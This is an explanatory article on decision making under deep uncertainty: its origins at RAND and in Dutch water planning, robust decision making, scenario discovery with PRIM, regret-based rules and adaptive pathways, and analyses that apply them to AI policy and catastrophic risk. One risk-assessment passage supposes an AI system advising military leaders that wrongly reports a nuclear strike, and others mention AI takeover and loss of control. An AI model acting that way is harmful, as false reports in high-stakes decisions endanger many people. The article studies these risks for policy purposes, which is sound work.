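# Decision making under deep uncertainty and its use in AI-risk analysis

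## What is deep uncertainty, and who developed methods for it?

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a school of policy analysis for choices whose consequences nobody can forecast with confidence. Its analysts test a proposed policy in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of complete sets of assumptions, each called a "future", and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the policy and test it again. The school developed mainly at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute in California, and among water planners in the Netherlands. Its best-known applications concern water supply, floods and climate change. A smaller body of work applies these methods, or similar ones, to artificial intelligence.

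### What makes uncertainty deep

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the definition that the field still uses. Uncertainty is deep when the analysts lack an answer to one of these questions, or when the people who share the decision cannot settle on the same answer:

- which models properly describe how the parts of a system act on one another;
- which probability distributions to use for the main variables and parameters of those models;
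- how to value the possible outcomes.

A gap in any one of these is enough to make uncertainty deep. The three authors took the phrase from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but the definition is their own. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a short RAND brief by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), left out the item about values. RAND's current web page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, includes it again.

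A decision can be deeply uncertain either because the parties to it don't know or because they don't agree. For example, two ministries that share a decision may each be sure of their own forecast. If the forecasts conflict and neither ministry can persuade the other, the decision is deeply uncertain despite their confidence.

A roulette player faces ordinary risk because the outcome is unknown but the odds are known exactly. The field's handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), traces the modern distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved the word "risk" for what people can calculate. The handbook describes four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the first level, such as mail delivery, the past is a good enough guide that people do not bother to measure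 the uncertainty. At the second, probabilities describe the problem well, as when a shopper chooses a supermarket line without knowing which will move fastest. At the third, there are only a few plausible futures and no probabilities for them, but people can still prepare, as a driver does by keeping an umbrella in the car. Deep uncertainty is the fourth level, where there are very many plausible futures or people know only that they do not know.

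Uncertainty is shallow in this sense when the people who must decide agree on a single probability distribution and have grounds for accepting it over its rivals, even if that distribution is extremely wide.

Marchau and colleagues list choosing where to live among the ordinary decisions that involve deep uncertainty. For example, a couple with a job offer in another city might have no model of how the move would change their friendships or later careers, and no sound basis for estimating the odds that the new employer will survive ten years. They might also disagree about whether income or living near family matters more.

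A company deciding whether to release an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can face the same gaps. Some of its engineers may think the model's behavior in testing is a fair guide to its behavior in use. Others may expect it to act differently once customers give it tasks that no tester thought of. The two groups hold rival accounts of cause and effect, and they have no record of failures from which to settle the odds because nobody has used the system yet. They may also disagree about how much delay a small chance of grave harm would justify. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes polarized debates over national strategy on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

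### Starting from the forecast or from the plan

Most quantitative policy analysis follows an order that DMDU writers call "predict-then-act". Analysts gather the evidence into a best estimate of the future, or into a probability distribution over futures, and then work out which policy does best given that estimate. The formal version ranks policies by expected value, the average of a policy's possible results, each weighted by its probability:

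EV(a) = Σ p(f) × v(a, f)

Here a is an action, f is a future, p(f) is the probability of that future, and v(a, f) is the value of the result if someone takes action a and future f occurs. Each part of the definition of deep uncertainty describes a problem in using this formula. Without an accepted model, nobody can work out what action a leads to in future f. Without accepted probabilities, there is no p(f). Without agreement on values, the parties will assign different values of v(a, f) to the same result.

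Statisticians and operations researchers developed many of the older tools in the 1950s, when computing power was scarce. Lempert and colleagues noted in the 2003 book that this scarcity made it important to reduce information about the future to a few best estimates. Cheap computing later removed that constraint.

Analysts in this school begin with a plan, often the one already in force, and ask under which assumptions it would miss its goals. In a 2013 brief, Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis "backward" and give a worked example. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, had a long-range plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. In 120 of them, it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate, counting the cost of any shortages. Three of six uncertain factors explained the failures,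 but only when they occurred together: a drop of 10 percent or more in rainfall, a drop of 3 percent or more in the share of rain reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected.

The agency could now work on that weakness. A revised plan kept the same early steps but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and correct course when it grew too large. This reduced the number of costly futures from 120 to about 30. The version the agency chose also included some extra early investment in recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25. Nobody had to settle how likely the dry futures were, and the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

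One of two complaints DMDU writers make against starting with a prediction is that it leads to gridlock. If an analysis must start from agreed assumptions, anyone who dislikes the likely conclusion has a reason to contest the assumptions, and the parties can spend years arguing over projections instead of policies. Lempert adds in lecture slides that competing analyses can make this worse, since each side gets its own numbers.

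The other complaint is overconfidence. A policy fitted closely to one forecast may be "brittle against surprise", in the words of the 2003 book, and a precise forecast can stop people from looking for what it leaves out. Marchau and colleagues give the Channel Tunnel as an example. Most forecasts of its passenger traffic did not account for low-cost airlines or price cuts by ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. The case shows that expensive forecasts can fail badly, but not that a DMDU study would have done better, because running a model many times doesn't reveal the effect of budget airlines if the model leaves them out.

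A dispute over US terrorism insurance is better evidence because analysts used both approaches on the same question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Their estimates depended on the assumption that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, which many people found unrealistic. RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, along with 16 other uncertain factors, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions.

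Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues credit the RAND study with a significant contribution to the debate, but it is hard for authors to judge the influence of their own study. The study still used likelihoods. It took a commercial firm's estimate of the chance of a large attack and tested how far off that estimate could be before the answer changed.

Both complaints apply most strongly to single best estimates. An analyst who uses wide probability distributions and revises them often can avoid much of the second. Marchau and colleagues expect DMDU studies to be worth the time and money when the uncertainty is deep, the decision maker has many policy options, and the system is too complex for experts to predict the results of policies by intuition. Where the uncertainties are well understood or the options are few, they expect little gain over traditional methods.

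### The people and institutions

The idea of using a model without believing its predictions came out of an argument about war games at RAND, which was building detailed combat simulations in the early 1980s. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, skeptics challenged the modelers to forecast the war. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give "insight". The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the model's predictions.

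Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, developed exploratory modelling as a way to handle deep uncertainty. He described it first in a report for the US Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), and then in a journal article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). Bankes distinguished two uses of models that people often confuse. Analysts can combine what they know into a model that predicts how a system will behave, or they can run a model many times under different assumptions to see what could follow from each. Exploratory modelling is the second use, and it doesn't require a faithful copy of the world as long as the set of runs is relevant to the decision.

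In 2001, RAND used a gift from Frederick S. Pardee to set up a center for this work, the Pardee Center, to study policy problems 35 to 200 years ahead. Two years later, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert and colleagues recommended considering hundreds to millions of scenarios, seeking robust strategies instead of optimal ones, making strategies adaptive, and having people and computers explore the results together. A strategy is robust, in their sense, if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They called the resulting method robust decision making, or RDM.

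The book's test case was sustainable development over the twenty-first century. The team tried several fixed policies in a simple model of the world economy and environment, and each failed under some conditions. The policy that held up best set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted every year to reach them, with relief if the costs rose too high. RAND colleagues stood in for the public and invented surprises to test it. The team made no policy recommendations from this exercise, since neither the model nor the consultation was detailed enough to support any.

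Dutch researchers were meanwhile developing methods for plans that change over time, which are useful in a country where engineers must size flood defenses without knowing the future sea level. Much of the work came from Delft University of Technology and from Deltares, a water research institute in the same city. Marjolijn Haasnoot of Deltares and her colleagues developed adaptive pathways, sequences of actions in which later steps depend on what planners observe. The Delta Programme, the national program for flood safety and water supply, adopted the adaptive approach. Warren Walker, a professor at Delft and one of the main figures in adaptive planning, linked the Dutch work to RAND, where he had been an analyst and project leader.

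In November 2013 the World Bank invited 40 specialists to Washington for a first meeting on the subject. The second took place at RAND a year later and, according to the DMDU Society's *annual meetings* page, led to the founding of the Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty. Lempert was its first president. The 2019 handbook appeared under the society's auspices, with two editors from Dutch universities, one from the Delta Programme and one from RAND. It covers a loosely related set of methods, with applications ranging from river basins to a mechanical latch. Besides RDM and the Dutch methods, it includes info-gap theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails, and engineering options analysis, which puts a value on flexibility in a design.

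The DMDU Society held a summer school in August 2026. Its *2026 annual meeting* page, for a conference that November in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, lists sessions on "Artificial Intelligence and DMDU" alongside coastal protection, energy and security.

### Climate assessment and the role of experts

The school has come closest to official acceptance in climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 governments in reports published every several years. Its three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) searched six rounds of these reports for DMDU ideas.

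The second round, in 1995, gave a clear example of deep uncertainty about values. Economists tried to compare the cost of climate damage with the cost of preventing it. They could not agree on how to discount future harm, and the attempt to put a price on lives in rich and poor countries caused an open confrontation. Governments and authors concluded that the global costs and benefits could not yet be assessed objectively.

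The IPCC first referred explicitly to DMDU ideas in its Third Assessment Report in 2001, which discussed RDM. Around the same time, the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios declined to say which scenarios were most likely, despite some pressure to do so, arguing that any such figures would mislead. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge a drawback that critics raise, which is that if experts withhold probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. The Fifth Assessment Report, in 2014, introduced adaptation pathways. The Sixth was the first to include "deep uncertainty" in its glossary, in nearly the same words as the 2003 definition.

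The Sixth report also changed how the IPCC presents sea-level rise. It separated projections based on well-understood processes from low-confidence projections that include a rapid loss of polar ice. It also gave the range of dates by which the sea might reach a given height. A planner who knows what height a barrier can withstand can use these dates directly to decide when to start on the next one.

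Lempert and colleagues found less explicit use in the working group on cutting emissions, though they think the ideas have influenced it. Their account calls for some caution because most of them had written for the IPCC, Lempert and Haasnoot helped to create the methods, and much of the practice they record is "consistent with" DMDU but might have arisen without it. There is little record of explicit use before the Sixth report. Outside the IPCC, the evidence of use is more direct. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used RDM to look for weaknesses in the management of the Colorado River, Costa Rica used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris Agreement, and flood managers in New Zealand used adaptive pathways to draw up a long-term plan.

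Lempert has since made a broader claim for the approach. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025), a RAND paper, starts from the past 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable and that it will surprise experts like everyone else. If experts keep offering predictions in such a period, he argues, they will often undermine trust in expertise and make decisions worse. He wants them to work with several models at once, keep learning, and develop robust policies with the people affected. He believes this could repair the broken conversation between experts, officials and the public.

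Lempert's companion essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), describes the aim as finding policies that lead to good outcomes "no matter what the future brings". The 2003 book made a more modest claim, since its final strategy still failed in a few futures. It described those futures so that decision makers could see the risk they would take if they chose not to guard against them.

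## How do the methods turn many futures into a decision?

An RDM study has five steps: setting out the problem, running each policy in many futures, searching the results for the conditions in which policies fail, comparing the policies, and revising them. Analysts can return to an earlier step at any point, for instance if the results show that they left out an option or a goal.

### Setting up the problem and running the model

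The participants begin by listing the uncertainties outside their control, the policies they could adopt and the measures they will use to judge success. They also need to describe how these affect one another, usually with a computer model.

In an early example of such a set-up, Robalino and Lempert asked in 2000 whether governments should subsidize low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy, both and neither, and judged each by world economic output and by emissions in the middle of the century. In their model, simulated producers chose among energy technologies using imperfect information, some of it from one another. Thirty inputs were uncertain, including how quickly new technologies would become cheaper and how much harm climate change would do.

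Both the tax and the subsidy followed rules that responded to events. The tax rose each year but returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the new technology reached a set market share, or if the technology's share was still below a lower threshold after a set number of years. Writing policies this way lets analysts test how a plan responds to change as well as how it starts.

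The next task is to choose the futures. Analysts often sample evenly across the plausible range of every uncertain input. Robalino and Lempert instead used a search program to find the most varied set of inputs that still fitted the evidence. Each future had to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and no technology could spread faster than the fastest on record. The search produced 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. An analyst who calibrated the model once and used it to forecast would have seen only one of these futures, with nothing in the historical record to show that it was the right one.

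### Finding the conditions of failure

Scenario discovery summarizes thousands of model runs so that people can use them to make a decision. Analysts mark each run as a success or a failure, usually by a threshold, and then use an algorithm to look for what the failures have in common. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, describes a transport plan for the Sacramento region meant to improve mobility and equity by 2035 while cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A run counted as a success only if the plan met all of its goals. The factors that best separated success from failure were the fuel efficiency of cars and how strongly people's driving responded to economic growth and to the cost of driving.

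The most common algorithm for this job is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, according to ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. It treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertain input, and works as follows:

1. It starts with a box that contains all the runs.
2. For each input, it tries cutting a thin slice from the top of the range and a thin slice from the bottom.
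3. It makes the cut that most increases the share of failures among the runs still in the box.
4. It repeats this "peeling" many times and keeps a record of each smaller box.
5. It then tries pasting slices back on, in case an earlier cut removed too much.

The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so no early cut limits the later ones much. The final box is a readable list of conditions, such as the three that together made the Inland Empire plan fail.

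Two measures describe how good a box is:

Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

Density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Analysts want a box with high coverage, which contains most of the cases where a policy fails, and high density, which means the policy fails in nearly every case inside the box. They also want the box to have few conditions, so that people can understand and remember it. These aims conflict because a larger box usually captures more failures but also more successes.

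*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source software package EMA Workbench, shows the trade-off using data from Bryant and Lempert's study of US energy policy. The policy would have required 25 percent of electricity and motor fuel to come from renewable sources by 2025, and the question was under what conditions it would become unacceptably expensive. That happened in 89 of 882 runs, so the starting box, which contained every run, had 100 percent coverage but only 10 percent density. PRIM reduced it to a box of 45 runs, all of them failures, which raised density to 100 percent but lowered coverage to 51 percent. The new box set limits on six of the study's nine uncertain factors. An analyst who found this box too narrow or too complicated could go back to an earlier, larger one, or run PRIM again on the failures that remained outside.

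PRIM can cut away too much when some inputs are categories instead of numbers. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) illustrates this with 110 runs, of which 30 are of interest. One input has only three possible values, so the smallest possible cut on it removes a whole category, including five of the 30 runs of interest. The simplest version of PRIM makes this cut because it raises density the most. A more lenient version divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, and so removes a thin slice along the other input instead. When Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tried lenient rules of this kind on data from published studies, they got better descriptions of the failures.

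The sides of PRIM's boxes are also parallel to the input axes. If a policy fails when the sum of two costs is too high, the true boundary is slanted and a box fits it badly. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can make slanted cuts, using artificial shapes whose boundaries they knew. It did no better than PRIM or an older method that cuts parallel to the axes.

### Comparing the policies

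Once they know where each policy fails, the participants need some way to compare them. Let v(a, f) again stand for the value of action a in future f. The regret of an action in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result that any available action would have had there:

R(a, f) = max over all actions a′ of v(a′, f) − v(a, f)

Analysts can then apply several rules:

- **Maximin** looks at the worst result of each action, min over f of v(a, f), and picks the action for which this is highest.
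- **Minimax regret** looks at the largest regret of each action, max over f of R(a, f), and picks the action for which this is lowest.
- **Satisficing** picks the action that is good enough in the largest share of futures. For a threshold T, the share is the number of futures in which v(a, f) ≥ T, divided by the number of all futures.

RDM studies most often use some form of satisficing. They can also apply it to regret, by counting the futures in which a policy's regret stays below a limit. No rule is best for every purpose, and the choice of rule can change which policy ranks highest.

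In this invented example, a government must choose how to regulate advanced AI without knowing whether progress will be slow or fast, or whether the technology's hazard will be low or high. Policy A is light rules. Policy B is strict licensing. Policy C is light rules with monitoring, plus stricter rules, written in advance, that take effect if the monitoring finds signs of danger. The table gives each policy's score out of 100, with its regret in parentheses.

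| Policy | 1: slow, low hazard | 2: fast, low hazard | 3: slow, high hazard | 4: fast, high hazard | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light rules | 90 (0) | 100 (0) | 40 (20) | 0 (55) | 0 | 55 |
| B: strict licensing | 45 (45) | 40 (60) | 60 (0) | 55 (0) | 40 | 60 |
| C: monitoring and preset tightening | 80 (10) | 85 (15) | 55 (5) | 35 (20) | 35 | 20 |

Maximin picks B, whose lowest score is 40, against 35 for C and 0 for A. That five-point difference between B and C decides the choice, even though C scores about twice as much as B when the hazard is low. Minimax regret picks C, because it is never more than 20 points behind the best policy, while A can be 55 points behind and B 60. Regret also depends on which policies are compared. If the government ruled out A, B's largest regret would fall from 60 to 45, even though B's scores would stay the same.

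The satisficing result depends on the threshold. If a score of 50 is good enough, C succeeds in three futures out of four and the others in two, so C wins. If 40 is good enough, B succeeds in all four futures and the others in three, so B wins. The people responsible for the decision should therefore choose the threshold before they see which policy it favors.

Scenario discovery also works on this small example. With a threshold of 50, A fails whenever the hazard is high. For C, a box defined only by "high hazard" has 100 percent coverage but only 50 percent density, because C succeeds in future 3. Adding "fast progress" to the definition raises the density to 100 percent. C fails in these cases because the tightening comes too late when progress is fast.

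### Using probabilities at the end

Someone who prefers expected value will want to know the probabilities. Let p be the probability of future 4, and suppose that the other three futures share the rest equally. The expected values are then:

EV(A) = 76.7 × (1 − p)

EV(B) = 48.3 × (1 − p) + 55p

EV(C) = 73.3 × (1 − p) + 35p

Policy A is best if p, the probability of future 4, is below about 0.09, C is best from there up to about 0.56, and B is best above that. An analyst can report these switching points without choosing a value for p. Two officials who put p at 0.15 and 0.50 disagree widely about the danger, but both should choose C. If one of them put p at 0.05 instead, that official should choose A, and the two would know to argue about whether p is above or below about 0.09.

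The switching points still depend on the equal split among the other futures. If all the remaining probability were on future 3, B would be best whatever the value of p. Analysts can deal with this by varying more than one probability and drawing a map of the results. (Whether counting futures brings in probabilities by the back door is a separate objection.)

Robalino and Lempert drew such a map for their climate study. One axis was the probability that problems such as poor information and aversion to risk would seriously slow the spread of new technology. The other was the probability of severe climate damage. The tax alone did best where both probabilities were low, and the tax with a subsidy did best elsewhere. The combination also lost little where it was the wrong choice, while the tax alone could lose a lot. Readers could find their own beliefs on the map and see which policy those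 beliefs supported.

The map covered only a few of the thirty uncertain inputs, so Robalino and Lempert then used a search program to vary the inputs they had not yet examined and look for a plausible future that would overturn their conclusion. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This does not prove their conclusion, but the search was a much harder test than changing one input at a time.

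Revising a policy often helps more than choosing carefully among the first proposals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government makes C tighten sooner. This raises its score in future 4 from 35 to 50, but false alarms reduce its score in future 2 from 85 to 80. The revised policy has the best worst case, and its largest regret is still 20. It reaches the threshold of 50 in every future and has the highest expected value for any p between about 0.09 and 0.82. The rules now disagree much less because they differed mainly in how much weight they gave to a serious weakness that the revised policy no longer has.

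### Planning when to change course

Policy C works only if someone notices the danger in time and has a response ready. The Dutch method of dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a way to plan such responses.

Planners first ask how much change each action can withstand before it stops meeting its goals. They call this limit an adaptation tipping point and express it as a condition, such as a certain sea level, instead of a date. They then work out which actions could take over at that point, and which could follow those. The result looks like a metro map, where each line is an action and each station is a place to switch to another.

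The IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake in the Netherlands, is a good example. A dam separates it from the sea, and sluices in the dam let surplus river water drain out at low tide. As the sea rises, it is lower than the lake for less of each day, so less water can drain. Eventually the sluices will not be able to drain all the winter inflow. The Dutch could then pump the water out, or let the lake rise with the sea and strengthen the dikes around it. In 2008 a government commission recommended letting the lake rise by as much as 1.5 meters. In 2014 the government instead decided to keep the winter level as it was until 2050, using pumps as well as sluices, and left open a smaller rise after that.

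Planners watch a signpost to see how close they are to the limit, and they start on the next action when the signpost reaches a trigger. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sluices will work until the sea has risen another 25 centimeters, that pumps take ten years to build, and that the sea could rise by up to 1 centimeter a year. The sea could rise 10 centimeters during construction, so work must begin when it has risen 15. That could happen in 15 years, or in 30 if the sea rises half as fast. The planners do not need to know which, as long as they keep measuring the sea level.

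They do need to be right about the fastest plausible rise, since pumps ordered at 15 centimeters would come too late if the sea rose 2 centimeters a year. They also have to keep the later options open. For instance, new houses along the present shoreline would make it more expensive to let the lake rise.

### When people disagree about the problem itself

In all of these examples, the participants share a model and a list of goals. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) tries RDM on a case in which the participants do not. A hypothetical town on the shore of a clean lake is considering economic development, which would make some residents better off but could pollute the lake and leave others worse off. Nobody knows how much pollution the lake can take before its condition changes sharply, how polluting the new businesses would be, or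 how well the town's policies would work.

Lempert and Turner gave the town three groups, based on a theory that links people's views of risk to their views of society. Broadly, egalitarians think nature is fragile, individualists think it recovers from most shocks, and hierarchists think it is safe within limits that experts can identify. Each group had its own assumptions about the lake, its own goals and its own preferred kind of regulation. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, a follow-up study, set out the rules. For egalitarians, the level of regulation was fixed. For the other two groups, it changed with the state of the lake:

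regulation = b × (pollution − target) + c × warning

The warning indicates that pollution is approaching the danger point, and b and c determine how strongly the town reacts to pollution and to the warning. The town could also pay for job training when unemployment rises.

Lempert and Turner first solved the problem separately for each group, using an optimization program to search for policies that no other policy could beat on one goal without doing worse on another. They then asked how each group's policy would perform if another group were right about the world. They measured regret as the distance between that policy's results and the nearest results that the other group's best policies could achieve.

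Lempert and Turner put the answers in a "utopia–dystopia matrix", with a row for each group's policy and a column for each group's view of the world. A group's utopia is the cell where it gets its policy and is right about the lake. The other cells show what happens when the people in charge are wrong. The comparison suggested a compromise that keeps regulation constant, as egalitarians prefer, until the economy becomes clean enough to pass a set threshold. They then searched for versions of this rule that did well by the standards of more than one group, so that people could support the same policy for different reasons.

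The exact policies are less reliable than the procedure. Schönwandt and colleagues reran the three worldviews with the same parameters and got noticeably different results. For egalitarians, they found a single best policy where Lempert and Turner had found a range. For hierarchists, some of the best policies reacted more to pollution than to the warning, the reverse of the original finding. They had used different optimization software and did not know the original random seed. They also stopped each search after 10,000 iterations, as the original study had, although their own tests suggested that a search needed at least 20,000 and in some cases about 80,000. Some of the difference may therefore come from unfinished searches.

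No real townspeople took part in the lake study. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, compared it with a three-year process in an Italian town at risk from landslides. Researchers there interviewed 43 people and found three explanations for the problem: overdevelopment of the mountain, heavier rainfall and a shortage of money. Residents joined the group whose explanation they found most convincing. Each group drew up a plan with experts, and the groups then negotiated a compromise. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks Lempert and Turner's method could have helped with the negotiation. She favors letting people keep their worldviews, because those who change their minds during such meetings usually change them back when they return to their communities. But she also asks whether the method's sophistication would keep some people from taking part.

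## What have analysts done with these methods on AI?

The fullest application of robust decision making to AI is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report on how a government could keep the economy growing as AI spreads without widening the gap between rich and poor too far. Sytsma thinks competition between the United States and China makes the question urgent because it may push AI through the economy before anyone has worked out a coherent policy.

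### Automation policy in thousands of futures

Sytsma's model separates two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation extends machines to tasks that people now do, as when a warehouse replaces its packers with robots. Vertical automation improves processes that machines already carry out, such as by making the warehouse's existing robots faster. Both can raise output, but only horizontal automation takes tasks directly away from workers.

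In the model, a government can encourage or discourage automation to different degrees. Sytsma combined these incentives and disincentives into 81 policy packages and simulated their results in thousands of futures. The futures differed in how quickly automation spread, how much it raised productivity, and how strongly production tasks depended on one another. When tasks depend on one another, one slow task can hold back the gains from speeding up all the others.

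Sytsma judged the packages by annual growth in income and inequality, by regret, and by robustness, meaning here the probability of reaching a desired outcome across the futures. He also looked for the values of the uncertain inputs at which a policy stopped working.

All of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Some also strongly encouraged horizontal automation, while others held it back. Which approach did better depended mainly on how hard it was to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spread without help. A government could therefore start with strong incentives for vertical automation and watch those two conditions before deciding how to treat horizontal automation.

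Several approaches could produce moderate growth, but growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy required a much more specific combination of technology and policy. This was true even when Sytsma accepted a larger rise in inequality.

For a government that wants at least to maintain historical growth while managing inequality, Sytsma suggests strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation. He thinks the government could do this largely through existing institutions, such as the tax system, labor organizations and professional standards. But the two kinds of automation are hard to tell apart. Upgraded customer-service software, for example, may answer the same questions faster and also handle complaints that used to go to staff. Sytsma calls for research on ways to measure the difference in firms and industries. Without such measures,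 a tax credit meant for vertical automation could pay for horizontal automation.

None of these measures counts accidents, misuse or loss of control over AI. A package could score well on all of them and still lead to dangerous systems sooner.

Sytsma left out the same dangers in a second RAND report five months later, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025). It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. It uses a different method, Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the uncertain inputs at random from probability distributions and runs the model once for each draw. The analyst then reports the average and spread of the results. Between 2025 and 2045, the Agent World economy grew faster than the Tool World economy by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and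 a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

Extreme runs probably account for much of that last figure. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make one economy only about twice as large as the other after twenty years, but in some of Sytsma's runs Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. The average therefore depends heavily on the probability the analyst gave these few runs. Sytsma used a regression tree, an algorithm that sorts runs by their input values much as scenario discovery does, to find which inputs best predicted the difference in growth. They were the rate at which computing power could be turned into AI agents and the rate of investment in computing. The two reports thus use similar computing tools, but the earlier one compares policies by how well they perform across futures, while the later one compares two worlds mainly by their average growth.

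The growth estimates assume that developers have solved AI safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and that the transition has no major costs. Sytsma estimates that, to justify giving up Agent World until 2045, the benefits the model leaves out, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on one's attitude to risk.

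Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years of GDP and that only AI agents could cause it. Giving up agents would then be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe exceeded roughly 2.4 to 5.6 percent. An official who put the risk at 1 percent and another who put it at 10 percent would reach opposite conclusions, and the growth model offers no way to determine which of them is right.

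### Catastrophic risk without probabilities

A 2022 law required the US government to assess the risks of global catastrophe. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did this assessment at RAND for the Department of Homeland Security in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Lempert was a co-author, and the AI chapter quotes the 2003 definition of deep uncertainty in full.

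They gave probabilities where the evidence allowed. For instance, the geological record suggests that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years. They gave no such figure for AI, because an AI catastrophe would be new and there is no record to count from. AI could also do much of its harm by making other disasters more likely, and some of those are already deeply uncertain. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, for example, range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

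Willis and colleagues doubted that asking experts in a structured way would fill the gap for a risk this new, but they did report several surveys. In both 2016 and 2022, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI at 5 percent. A similar survey in 2019 gave 2 percent. Willis and colleagues treated these answers as evidence of what researchers believe.

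For each hazard, they described pathways, or sequences of steps by which it could lead to disaster. In one pathway, an AI system that advises military leaders wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike, and a leader orders retaliation. Laying out the steps shows where someone could intervene, for example by keeping human oversight of high-risk decisions or by making sure operators can switch back to an earlier version of a system. Analysts can see that a check at one of these points would help without knowing the probability of the whole sequence.

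The study's advice on managing the risks closely resembles RDM. Willis and colleagues recommend stress-testing combinations of measures against a wide range of plausible scenarios and choosing robust, adaptable strategies. They did not run these tests because their task was to assess the risks.

Their treatment of AI takeover fits poorly with this approach. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, but also wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" it could occur in the next 30 years. Elsewhere they warned readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability. Readers could easily take the 30-year remark as reassurance, although it reflects a lack of evidence about a technology whose course the study calls deeply uncertain.

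They also considered it impractical to plan for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe because the possible pathways were too uncertain. Yet for catastrophes in general, the study's final chapter recommends investing in resilient communities, capable government and civil defense, which would help against many, and possibly all, of the six hazards.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues that "a little math" shows it would be harder for AI to cause human extinction than many people believe. His argument is only about extinction, and a disaster could fall far short of that and still be a catastrophe by the standards of Willis and colleagues, who count the collapse of governments and economies as well as deaths.

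Sytsma could test automation policies across thousands of futures, while Willis and colleagues could only recommend stress tests. This is probably partly because economists have established theories of growth to build on, whereas Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modeling of AI catastrophe.

Analysts can ask experts to compare policies that nobody knows how to simulate. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which policies would work against harms such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel typically answers the same questions in several rounds and members can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. If the members share a mistaken assumption,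 further rounds may only make them more confident in it, whereas an RDM analyst would vary that assumption to see whether the ranking of policies changed.

### Scenarios, exercises and desirable futures

Much of the other work on AI futures relies on written scenarios and group discussion. It often has the same purpose as RDM, but it does not run policies through a simulation model.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for testing their policies. The office built an earlier set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the office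 rewrote the evidence and split one factor in two. The six factors are now AI capability, who has access to the technology, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

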